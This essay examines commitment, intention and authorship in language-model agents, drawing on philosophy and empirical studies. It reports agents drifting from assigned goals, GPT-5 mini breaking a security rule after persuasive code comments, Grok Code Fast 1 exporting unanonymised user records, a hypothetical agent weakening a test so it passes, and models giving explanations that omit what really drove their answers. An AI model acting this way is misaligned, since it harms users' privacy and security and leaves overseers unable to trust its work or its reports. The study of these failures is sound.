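Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. If someone has booked a trip to New York to see a musical and a favourite artist then announces a concert in Washington, it may be sensible to reconsider the trip and still go to New York. A check for whether to reconsider is only useful if it takes less effort than full deliberation, so it will sometimes prompt reconsideration unnecessarily or fail to prompt it when it should. Cariani suggests reconsidering whenever a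 conflicting option looks good enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to assess, such as who is performing.

How often an agent should reconsider its plan depends on how quickly its environment changes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with simulated agents that earned points by filling holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. Bold agents, which finished each plan before reconsidering, did better when the grid changed slowly, while cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step, did better when it changed fast. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) describes the same trade-off in language-model agents. Committing to a long plan risks failed actions, but committing to a short one means calling the model more often.

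An agent whose plans are too unstable can take much longer to finish a task. Suppose it can choose between two equally good repairs, each of which takes five steps in a row, and switching loses all progress. If it picks one and sticks to it, it finishes in five steps. If it chooses at random before every step, it needs 31 on average. If it stays with its current repair nine times in ten, the average drops to about 6.2, so a commitment can be useful without being unbreakable.

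### Persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made the idea precise in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). They said that an agent x has a persistent goal that p when

P-GOAL(x, p) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

In words, the agent x believes that p is false now and has the goal that p become true later. The agent keeps this goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true. BEL stands for belief, and □¬p means that p is false from now on.

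In this system, the agent's goals include everything that is true in all the futures it has chosen. If a man has chosen to see the dentist and is sure it will hurt, his goals technically include being hurt. But he isn't committed to it. If he learns that the treatment might be painless, he'll stop assuming it will hurt, and he won't look for another way to get hurt.

Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical, because it doesn't depend on the reason for having the goal. They therefore defined a weaker kind that adds a condition q, such as "the developer still wants this". The agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe q is false.

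None of this determines when the agent should act. An agent could keep a persistent goal for years and do nothing about it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this the activation problem: a system with standing commitments still has to judge whether a situation calls for acting, asking, waiting or leaving things alone.

### Three ways of staying committed

Belief-desire-intention systems, usually called BDI systems, are programs with separate records of what they take to be true, what they are trying to achieve and which plans they have adopted. According to *Planning Agents*, the first was PRS, which Georgeff and Amy Lansky described in 1987. Anand Rao and Georgeff later worked out a logic for such systems. They represented beliefs, goals and intentions as sets of branching futures, and they used it to distinguish three kinds of commitment:

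| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | If the repair looks impossible | If the developer cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | carries on | carries on |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | stops | carries on |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | stops | stops, if it accepts the change |

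An open-minded agent also stops when success looks impossible, because Rao and Georgeff didn't allow an agent to have a goal it thought it couldn't reach. Single-minded commitment resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal but is slightly weaker. An agent that doesn't know whether a repair is possible may drop the intention under Rao and Georgeff's rule, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent has to keep going until it believes the repair is impossible.

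*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) applies these ideas to language-model agents. The intention becomes a written plan or a queue of tool calls, and the system works through it unless something such as new evidence or a failed precondition triggers a review.

### A task list and three surprises

Suppose the coding agent starts the day by writing this list:

1. Write a test that reproduces the loss of users' settings.
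2. Rewrite the settings file so that login works.
3. Leave the existing tests unchanged.
4. Run all the tests and report to the developer.

The agent rewrites the settings file, but the login test still fails. The goal isn't achieved and there is no sign that it's impossible, so all three kinds of committed agent keep it. They should give up this particular edit, and means-end coherence then requires them to find another way to make login work.

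The agent now notices that it could change the login test to accept any password. Item 3 rules this out, so the agent doesn't have to consider how much time it would save. Without that item, and with "make the login test pass" as the goal, the shortcut would achieve the goal as written, and a perfectly committed agent might take it. Commitment to a badly stated goal can therefore lead an agent to achieve the wrong thing. The agent should still be willing to reconsider item 3 if it has good reason to, such as finding that the test enforces a password rule that the company has abolished. It could then perhaps ask the developer.

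In the afternoon, the developer writes that the company is buying a login service, so the agent should stop repairing the old login but still restore the lost settings. The blind and single-minded agents continue the repair. The open-minded agent stops, and so does an agent whose goal depended on the developer still wanting the repair. An agent that stops then has to revise the list. Item 2 no longer has a purpose, but item 1 still does, because reproducing the loss will help restore the settings.

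An agent that decided afresh at every step would handle the new instruction well, since it would have no old plan to get in the way. But earlier, after the failed test, it would have to compare every possible repair again. The shortcut would also tempt it repeatedly. If it considered the shortcut at each of 100 steps, with a 2% chance of taking it each time, the probability that it would take it at some point would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. An agent with the same weakness that decided once and stuck to its decision would take the shortcut only 2% of the time.

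### Trading under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models hold to a goal under pressure. They told a model managing an investment portfolio either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in it. They then gave it emails and news stories that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to adopt it. The drift score was the drop in the share of the budget spent on stocks that suited the assigned goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60%, for example, scored 0.2.

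With a simple instruction to maximise profits, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted less when told that this was their "one and only goal". In a harder version, the model first had to make money so that it could cut emissions later, and then had to switch to cutting them. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought across 240 runs, even after 64 rounds. The models were worse at selling the stocks they already had than at choosing new ones.

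Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. When they replaced the money-making phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell, so distance from the instruction didn't explain the drift. When they kept the messages but replaced the model's replies with nonsense, drift rose as the nonsense got longer. They treat this as only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

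If they are right, good results under pressure may not show commitment either. A model that buys clean stocks because it bought them last time will appear fully committed to its goal. Copying and commitment lead to different actions only when the earlier actions no longer fit the goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models in this situation.

These models showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of ordinary pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave them the transcript of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten more rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept drifting, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal. Most models recovered when the task was to sort a queue of patients in a simulated emergency room.

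In another test, the experimenters changed the goal in the model's instructions from profits to emissions after 15 rounds, without telling the model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on making money, while the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before answering usually switched. Qwen's readiness to adopt another model's drift suggests that it was following its history rather than showing blind commitment to a goal. But a person who found, without warning, that their instructions no longer matched their own work might be confused too.

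### Forgetting a rule or rejecting it

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve coding tasks and a standing rule, and ran each condition ten times. One rule was to save time by relying on an earlier security check instead of repeating it. The code contained comments with arguments that this was unsafe. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task was breaking it in every run. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

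Makowski (2016) argues in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* that Bratman's norm of stability needs a further norm to cover plans that people abandon without reconsidering them. GPT-5 mini, however, had apparently reconsidered, since a second model that read its work judged that it was breaking the rule deliberately. A warning about security is a decent reason to reconsider, but the agent then broke the rule because of a comment that anyone with access to the code could have written, when it could have asked first. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, compromised privacy. After comments about how useful the data would be, it sometimes exported users' records without making them anonymous.

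### Following a written plan

For Bratman, a committed agent should follow its plans as well as have goals. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models repaired software under eight sets of instructions. The standard plan was to explore the code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it and check the patch. Restating the plan every five steps improved the success rate, while leaving out a step often did more harm than giving no plan.

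But following the plan wasn't always a sign of commitment to it. Some models went through most of the standard steps even when given no plan, presumably because they had learned them in training. When the instructions put the patch before the test that reproduces the bug, Devstral-small still tended to write the test first. GPT-5 mini often skipped that test on easy bugs, which may have been sensible. Liu and colleagues don't think strict compliance is always desirable, and Bratman wouldn't either.

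In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write their own plans and then work step by step with the plan in their context. On three of the four benchmarks, the models completed the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs. These figures are rough because the automatic checker agreed only modestly with human raters, though the raters agreed no better with each other.

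The models kept to longer plans less often, but this alone doesn't show that commitment fades, since more steps give more chances to stray. On household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven, nearly the same fall as a constant 80% chance of keeping to each step would produce. Gemma-4, however, dropped from 50% to 5%, where a constant chance would have left it at about 36%. It was more likely to stray at each step of the longer plans, because of something about the plans themselves or the harder tasks that call for them.

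### Could a machine be committed?

Bratman describes intentions entirely by what they do, so a state in a computer could count as an intention, and he helped to design a system that would have such states. Some philosophers think intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires, but Cariani points out that this hardly matters to someone building an agent, as long as the combination plays the right role.

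Labelling part of a program "intention" doesn't make it one. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned in 1976 that programmers fool themselves with names like that. If a stored plan really functions as an intention, editing it should change the means the system looks for and the options it excludes. Hattiangadi's objection in Facal's report, that language models reproduce patterns in text, doesn't apply to a BDI program like PRS, because PRS has an explicit store of adopted plans.

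One might also doubt that a powerful enough machine would need commitments. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that an ideal reasoner can manage with a strategy, which specifies what to do in every situation, and that plans become important for reasoners with limited capacity. Cariani accepts that a separate filter could be redundant if deliberation took very few resources, but thinks that open-ended tasks, such as finishing a half-written script, will remain too complex for this. Even a very fast coding agent uses computing resources each time it calls the model, and people may have made plans that rely on the agent sticking to its own.

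### Diaries and ropes

A harder objection is that the coding agent's commitment is in its notes and scaffold, not in the agent itself. The model's weights are the same before and after it adopts the plan. If someone deletes the task list between sessions, the commitment is lost too.

People also store their plans outside their heads. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known argument about this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook holds some of his beliefs, since he trusts it and uses it as other people use their memory. If they are right, a diary that someone consults in this way could hold an intention too. Critics reply that a tool can help someone think without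 becoming part of their mind, but they can still accept that Otto intends to go to the museum and needs the notebook to carry out that intention.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language-model agents whose goals are stored as text. One of them, in a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023, began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Park and colleagues reported that five of the twelve invited agents turned up. Four others said they were interested but hadn't planned to come, which is roughly Bratman's distinction between wanting and intending. All the agents had text memories, so commitment depends on what a system does with the text and not just on having it.

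The transcripts from GPT-4o mini support this. Menon and colleagues gave several models the same instructions and the same record, and only some returned to the original goal, so the text can't explain the difference between them. But the text also mattered, since models that had held to the goal on their own drifted when they were given a bad record. The commitment therefore seems to belong to the model and its records together, and on a functional account that whole system is a good candidate for the agent.

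A scaffold that enforces a plan is more like the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast than like a diary. Ulysses needed the ropes because he expected his resolve to fail. When Oota and colleagues' software divided a task into parts and made DeepSeek-V4 work through them in order, its success on household tasks rose from 48% to 84%. (Another arrangement reached 92%, but it made several attempts and picked the best.) The system as a whole stuck to its plan more reliably, but this is little evidence of whether the model would have done so if the software hadn't forced it to.

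The comparison with diaries also depends on whether the agent treats its notes as decisions. Someone who reads "dentist, 3 pm" in her diary takes the matter as settled because she settled it herself, and she wouldn't give the same weight to a note that a stranger had slipped between the pages. GPT-5 mini came to give strangers' comments more weight than its standing rule. If the coding agent did the same with its own task list, the list would just be more text to consider. One could test this by putting the same sentence in the agent's task list in some runs and in a stranger's comment in others, then checking whether it has more influence when it comes from the list.

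## What makes an action the agent's own?

A woman who keeps an appointment because she wrote it in her diary treats the decision as hers. Philosophers call this relation authorship, meaning that the action is the agent's own doing and not merely something that happened in her. On Davidson's causal theory, an action requires only that a suitable desire and belief cause a movement in the right way. Critics object that this leaves out the agent, because the theory includes a desire, a belief and a movement but not someone who acts.

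David Velleman pressed this complaint in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992). In one of his examples, a man meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His remarks get sharper, they quarrel, and the friendship ends. He later realises that old grievances had made him want to end it and that this desire had shaped what he said. His desire and belief caused his words, yet he may feel that it was his resentment speaking, not him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Velleman concluded that such states do not "add up to the agent's being involved". The feeling alone proves little, since people also talk this way to escape blame, but a theory of authorship should let us tell when they are right.

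### The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt had already suggested an answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He compares two men who are addicted to the same drug and always give in. One hates his addiction. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this wish for a particular desire to lead to action a second-order volition. Because the man has one, he can sensibly say that the craving moves him against his will, although the craving is his. The other addict may feel the same conflict, but he doesn't care which side wins. Frankfurt calls him a wanton, and thinks all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children are wantons too.

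Wanting to have a desire isn't enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving, to understand them better, without wanting it to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt allows that a wanton may deliberate very well about how to get what he wants, so a coding agent's sensible reasoning about how to repair a program doesn't show that it cares what moves it. It would be better evidence if the agent noticed that it tended to alter failing tests and made the test files read-only before it started work. Even that would be ambiguous, because an agent that just wanted the tests left intact would have reason to do the same.

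Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order volition should have any special authority, since it is just one more desire in the conflict. Someone could be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings, and a third-order desire would raise the same question again. Frankfurt had anticipated this and replied that a person can identify with a desire "decisively", after which no further question remains. Watson thought this was arbitrary because it ends the series without explaining why the last desire is any more the person's own.

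Watson's alternative separates what people value from what moves them. Their values are the aims and principles they would defend in a calm moment, and together with their beliefs these produce judgements about what to do. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when she sees no reason to stay married, but her aversion isn't one of her values. On this view, people act freely when their values determine what they do. They can reject any one value in the light of others, but they can't stand back from all their values at once, because they would have no standpoint left from which to judge them. The series therefore ends at a point that isn't arbitrary.

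If what a language model writes expresses its judgement, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a split of this kind when it concluded that it should measure the blocks again and then didn't. In the introduction to the anthology *Free Will* (1982), Watson admits a problem for both his own account and Frankfurt's. The citizens of *Brave New World* might endorse their desires wholeheartedly and act on them, but only because others conditioned them to.

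### A desire that does the agent's job

Velleman doubted that values make an action the agent's own, because people can feel alienated from their values too. Speaks (2004) explains in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action* that Velleman looked for a motive that nobody could disown while still acting as an agent. His candidate was the desire to act in accordance with reasons. When a woman considers whether to give in to anger, this desire drives her thinking. If she asks whether she should be moved by the desire to act in accordance with reasons, she is looking for a reason, so that desire is still motivating her. When she decides, it adds its force to the motive supported by better reasons. Velleman concluded that this desire does what we ordinarily say the agent does.

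Speaks finds two different desires here. A desire to act for some reason or other is very hard to lose, but it doesn't favour either of two motives that each come with reasons. A desire to act for the best reasons could favour one, but people can lose that desire and remain agents. Alfred Mele objects more simply that no desire can be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. He would say that the addict does take part in his action, only in a defective way. Bratman appeals to certain policies, such as giving one's anger no weight in an argument, rather than to a motive that is impossible to disown. He thinks these policies can represent where a person stands because they help to unify the person's life over time.

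In *Agency and Alienation* (2004), Jennifer Hornsby argues that philosophers go wrong by looking for the agent among events inside the body. She imagines Jane receiving a full account of the nerve impulses involved when an arm goes up, with no mention of an organism. Jane can learn from it how the arm rises, but she won't find anybody raising it, and describing one more brain event wouldn't help. Hornsby starts instead from a whole person with the capacity to raise her arm, which she exercises when she tries to raise it and it goes up as a result. Hornsby accepts that this account is circular. It can't tell us whether an unfamiliar machine acts, because we would first have to know whether the machine has such capacities. But if she is right, failing to find an agent among a model's weights doesn't show that the model isn't one, since we wouldn't find an agent among a person's neurons either.

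### Korsgaard on becoming one agent

Korsgaard also thinks that an action has to come from the whole person. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (2008) she contrasts two pictures of the mind. In the "combat model", which she finds in Hume, reason and passion fight for control. Whichever wins, the movement comes from a force inside the person rather than from the whole person. In the "constitutional model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, the parts have different jobs, like the institutions of a state. Passions make proposals and reason decides on them, so the result belongs to the person as a law belongs to the whole state, including those who voted against it.

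In *The Normative Constitution of Agency* (2014), Korsgaard argues that people aren't automatically unified. To count as the cause of their own movements, they have to unify themselves by following principles. Her main argument is that if someone acts on a desire just this once, with no implication for any similar case, nothing distinguishes her from whichever desire is strongest. If she instead acts on a principle that would also apply tomorrow, something stays the same while her desires come and go.

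The coding agent that added a cache in one session and removed it in the next was acting on whichever complaint it had read last. A settled rule for trading memory against speed would have made it act as one agent across both sessions. But a thermostat also follows the same rule every day, so consistency isn't enough to make an action the agent's own. Korsgaard also requires the agent to adopt its principle on reflection.

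Michael Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, doubts that this reasoning leads all the way to Kant's categorical imperative, the demand to act only on principles that one could will as universal laws. He also finds Korsgaard's notion of an agent's unity problematic. One reason to be cautious about that notion is that much ordinary action seems not to require such unity. For example, a man still acts when he orders soup on a whim, with no view about what he should order tomorrow.

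### Knowing without looking

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) ties action to a special kind of knowledge rather than desire. If someone is doing something intentionally, we can ask her "Why?" and expect a reason. A woman moving a pencil can answer that she is drawing a robot, and she knows this without watching her hand. Knowing about a movement without observation doesn't make it intentional. A man falling asleep can feel his leg jerk without looking, but he doesn't know in that way what caused it. Someone who jumps at a loud bang does know what made her jump, but the bang wasn't her reason for jumping.

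In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe called the agent's knowledge practical, and she explained the term with a shopping list. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. The two lists could be identical, but when a list and the basket don't match, the detective changes his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket.

A coding agent's notes could work like the detective's list or like the shopper's. Suppose the notes say that the agent is leaving the tests alone, and it finds that it has altered one. If it corrects the notes, they were a record, like the detective's list, but if it restores the test, they were working more like the shopper's.

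Anscombe thought that people always know what they are doing intentionally. Davidson disagreed, and imagined a man pressing hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once, who doesn't know whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he has made that copy intentionally. John Schwenkler's chapter *Practical Knowledge* also concludes that intentional action doesn't strictly require this knowledge. The knowledge may still be typical of such action, which would make a complete lack of it worrying.

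Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), argue that AI systems can't take part in giving reasons. They think people learn to explain themselves among other conscious beings, and an AI's explanations only simulate this, however convincing they are. On this view consciousness is a requirement, and no test of a machine's explanations could show that the machine meets it. Anscombe's distinction leaves more to investigate. A language model rereads everything it has written, so it could always find out what it did by looking, as the detective does, but experiments can test whether it has any other way of knowing.

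### Keshet's argument

The engineer Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, brings several of these ideas together in an argument about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself in this way, an agent needs two things, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action.
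3. An agent that has both has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have neither, so they don't have this kind of free will.
5. It therefore makes no sense to hold a transformer morally responsible.

"Intentionality" here means being about something. When someone sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to her. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that displays 22°C has only derived intentionality, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who designed it or use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own and being able to answer for it.

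The title refers to how a model produces text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. Suppose a coding agent has written "Next I will" and the next word will be one of four verbs, each naming something it could do to the login test. The first column of numbers gives the model's probabilities, and the others show how common settings change each word's chance of being picked.

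| Next word | Model's probability | Always pick the likeliest | Draw from the top two | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fix | 60% | 100% | 71% | 83% |
| rerun | 25% | 0% | 29% | 14% |
| skip | 10% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| delete | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At 1, it would use the model's own probabilities, and the agent would write "delete" one time in twenty. Keshet says such a draw is not a choice, because randomness makes an outcome uncertain but does not make it anyone's action.

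That seems right, but it doesn't help the argument much. Keshet's verdict on the model is the same even if the software always picks the most likely word, which leaves no randomness. The source of the probabilities matters more. If adding "leave the existing tests unchanged" to the agent's instructions cuts the chance of "delete" from 5% to almost nothing, the agent's behaviour has responded to a reason, however the software then picks a word.

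### Responsibility and commitment

Keshet supports premise 1 by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who does harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, and only the deceiver deserves blame. Negligence is a harder case. We blame a father who forgets that his child is in the bath, although forgetting doesn't express a commitment. Keshet could answer that the father is the kind of agent who can make commitments and that he failed to live up to one. The premise would then be about what kind of agent someone is rather than about each thing they do.

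The conclusion also concerns only moral responsibility. A dog isn't morally responsible for a hole it digs, but it still dug the hole. So even a sound version of the argument would leave open whether a language model is an agent in a less demanding sense.

In premise 2, Keshet requires that the agent hold to a plan and that the commitment mean something to the agent. He cites Bratman, among others, but Bratman's self-governing policies are states that can be described by what they do, so someone could accept Bratman's account of commitment and reject the further requirement. Premise 3 is less contentious here, because free will in Keshet's sense requires acting for reasons and owning what one does, and he says it doesn't depend on indeterminism.

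### Does the mechanism rule out an author?

Much of the case for premise 4 relies on descriptions of the mechanism. Keshet describes a transformer as a mapping from input tokens to output probabilities, and infers that it doesn't deliberate, evaluate alternatives or commit itself. But one could also describe a brain as a mapping from sensory signals to muscle movements. That mapping is partly random too, because nerve cells release their chemical signals only some of the time. This description wouldn't mention deliberation, even though people do deliberate.

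Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, compares the missing agent with an older puzzle about whether mental causes can have any effect if physical causes are sufficient. One response to that puzzle, which Himmelreich also considers for agents, is to deny that a cause at one level excludes a cause at another. List's argument about levels of description is similar. If this is right, the fact that a model computes probabilities is not evidence against its authorship of an action. It isn't evidence for authorship either, since a thermostat also has a low-level description and nobody thinks it deliberates.

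Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He writes that developers train transformers to predict the next token of existing text, and that "Sampling is not used during training". This is true of the first stage, but in reinforcement learning developers have the model generate its own attempts and reward the ones that succeed. Suppose it makes eight attempts to repair a program and three pass the tests. In one simple method, a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the average is 0.375. Training then makes the tokens in the three successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and those in the other five less likely, with a weight of −0.375. What the model learns therefore depends on which tokens it sampled and on whether the resulting programs work, which is not a statistical fact about language.

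On Butlin's account, this kind of training could give a system goals. It doesn't establish that the system owns its actions. If deleting the login test also earned a point, the same training would teach the model to delete it.

### Whose meaning is it?

Keshet also supports premise 4 with arguments about meaning. In 1980, John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook for manipulating symbols. The man answers well but doesn't understand his answers. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols defined only by other symbols never get a meaning of their own, like the entries in a dictionary of a language one doesn't speak. Keshet thinks models trained only on text are in this position. He says models that also take in images or sound are only slightly better off, because they often rely on text and describe things that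 aren't there.

The dictionary comparison fits a single chatbot reply better than it fits a coding agent, which can write that the login test is failing, then run the test and find out that it was wrong. OpenAI's agents were wrong about the scorer, but their error doesn't look like a fault in a thermometer, since they were working normally and had picked up the idea from a paper. A model that sometimes ignores an image still has some grounding, though it is imperfect.

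Keshet can reply that the agent's corrections still mean nothing to the agent. Dennett would deny that anyone has the intrinsic meaning this reply requires. In *The Intentional Stance* he argued that human meaning is also derived, from natural selection, which shaped our brains to serve the survival of our genes. Few people find this easy to believe about their own thoughts, but anyone who rejects it needs to say what gives a state meaning for its owner, and Keshet deliberately stays neutral about that.

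In the paper's appendix, Keshet replies to functionalists about the mind in general that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. Most functionalists would agree, because they care about the states between input and output as well as the match. To refute them, Keshet would have to show that a transformer's inner states have the wrong organisation, or that no organisation could be enough.

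Keshet's answer to compatibilists is closer to being testable. Compatibilists think that people can be free even if everything they do has prior causes, as long as they respond to reasons. Keshet accepts this and says that transformers fail the condition because "statistical correlations" govern their behaviour. But a system can respond to reasons by means of correlations, and we can test how far it does by changing the reasons and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Keshet also notes that a model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking one, without reconciling the two. If the two answers come from separate conversations, the inconsistency is a problem only if the agent persists across both. A single agent that contradicted itself within one task without noticing would be a better example for Keshet.

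### Recognising one's own words

Keshet says there is no evidence of self-attribution in these models. Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues looked for some in *Know Thyself?* (2025) by asking ten language models whether they had written various texts. The models rarely did better than chance. When they had to name the model that wrote a text, only four of the ten ever named themselves, and the answers overall heavily favoured the GPT and Claude families.

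Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2025) had more success with a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could tell its own writing from people's. They found a pattern in its internal activity associated with recognising a text as its own. When they strengthened this pattern while the model read a text, the model claimed to have written the text, and when they weakened the pattern, the model denied having written it.

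We can learn little about practical knowledge from either result. Recognising one's style in a finished text takes observation, just as recognising one's handwriting does. Failing to recognise a text doesn't show that one didn't write it, since a woman may be unable to pick out an email she wrote ten years ago.

### Reporting one's reasons

Answering Anscombe's "Why?" is a better test. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions containing a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning looked like an explanation of why the model chose its answer, but it usually left out the hint that had changed that answer.

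When Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This false account counts less against the model's agency than it might seem to, because Anscombe requires an agent to know what she is doing and why, but not how her brain does it, and Claude was right that it was adding.

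People also misreport why they act. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers praised the quality and denied that position had affected their choice. They had still chosen the stockings themselves, so one false explanation doesn't show that a system has no reasons. This argument wouldn't cover a system whose explanations never matched its behaviour.

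Some models' reports do match how they choose. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between things like flats and loans according to secret weights on features such as natural light and quiet. The training examples contained only the choices, yet the models could afterwards report the weights fairly accurately. Practice at reporting made them more accurate, even about choices they hadn't been trained to make. The models might have worked out the weights by imagining a few choices and observing what they would pick, which would be closer to the detective's knowledge than the shopper's.

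An experiment by Lindsey (2025) in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* comes closest to separating the two. He asked Claude models for the first word that came to mind after a sentence about a crooked painting, but put an unrelated word, "bread", into the reply himself. When he asked whether they had meant to say it, they usually said it was an accident. He then repeated the test, but also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the models' activity at a point before the word appeared. This time the models accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having chosen it.

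The transcript was the same both times, so the model wasn't relying on the transcript alone. It was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal states, which is some evidence that it can own or disown an output. But it made this check after the word appeared, whereas Anscombe's shopper knows what he is buying while he buys it. The models were also unreliable in related tests. When Lindsey planted a concept in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, the model noticed and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

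A model can also accept a single word as its own much more easily than a day's work. In Menon and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 inherited GPT-4o mini's bad trades and went back to the assigned goal. It may have disowned those trades, or accepted them as its own mistakes and corrected them. The drift score doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures what the models bought. Researchers could find out by asking the model, before its next trade, whether it had made the last one and why.

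## Must an agent maintain itself?

The accounts so far mostly start from people, and the question is then how much of what people have a machine could share. Another tradition starts from single cells. Its members think that agency is as old as life, and so much older than the ability to form a plan or answer Anscombe's "Why?". On this view, a bacterium, unlike a computer, has a stake in what happens to it. A bacterium falls apart unless it keeps rebuilding itself, so its activity can go well or badly for it, regardless of what anyone else thinks.

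### How a cell keeps itself going

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components and boundary, which in turn keep the network going. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. If the reactions stop, nothing repairs the membrane, and once it fails the chemicals drift apart.

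Autopoiesis is all or nothing, since the network either keeps producing itself or doesn't. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that this can't explain why a cell is better off in some survivable conditions than in others. Suppose a cell needs at least 10 units of sugar, has 40, and is losing 5 a minute. It will stay autopoietic for another six minutes, and the definition doesn't require it to do anything about the loss in that time. Di Paolo added a requirement he called adaptivity, which means the cell must register that it is approaching a limit and change what it does before it gets there, perhaps by swimming somewhere else.

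The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio describe the same circularity in terms of constraints. A constraint steers a process without getting used up in it. For example, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and remains afterwards, and a membrane lets some molecules through and keeps others out. But enzymes eventually break down and membranes leak, so something has to replace them. In a cell, one enzyme helps to make the membrane, and the membrane holds in the materials from which the cell builds new copies of the enzyme. Moreno and Mossio call this closure of constraints, meaning that each constraint in the set depends on at least one of the others and helps to maintain at least one other. A pipe is also a constraint, but the water it steers doesn't make the pipe. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) write in *A Matter of Time* that organisms produce and maintain the constraints that make their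 own changes possible.

### Three conditions

The best-known attempt to derive a definition of agency from these ideas about life is Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). They complained that definitions like Russell and Norvig's rely on words such as "perceiving" and "acting", which need explaining as much as "agent" does. They started from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment, and drew a condition from each part of it.

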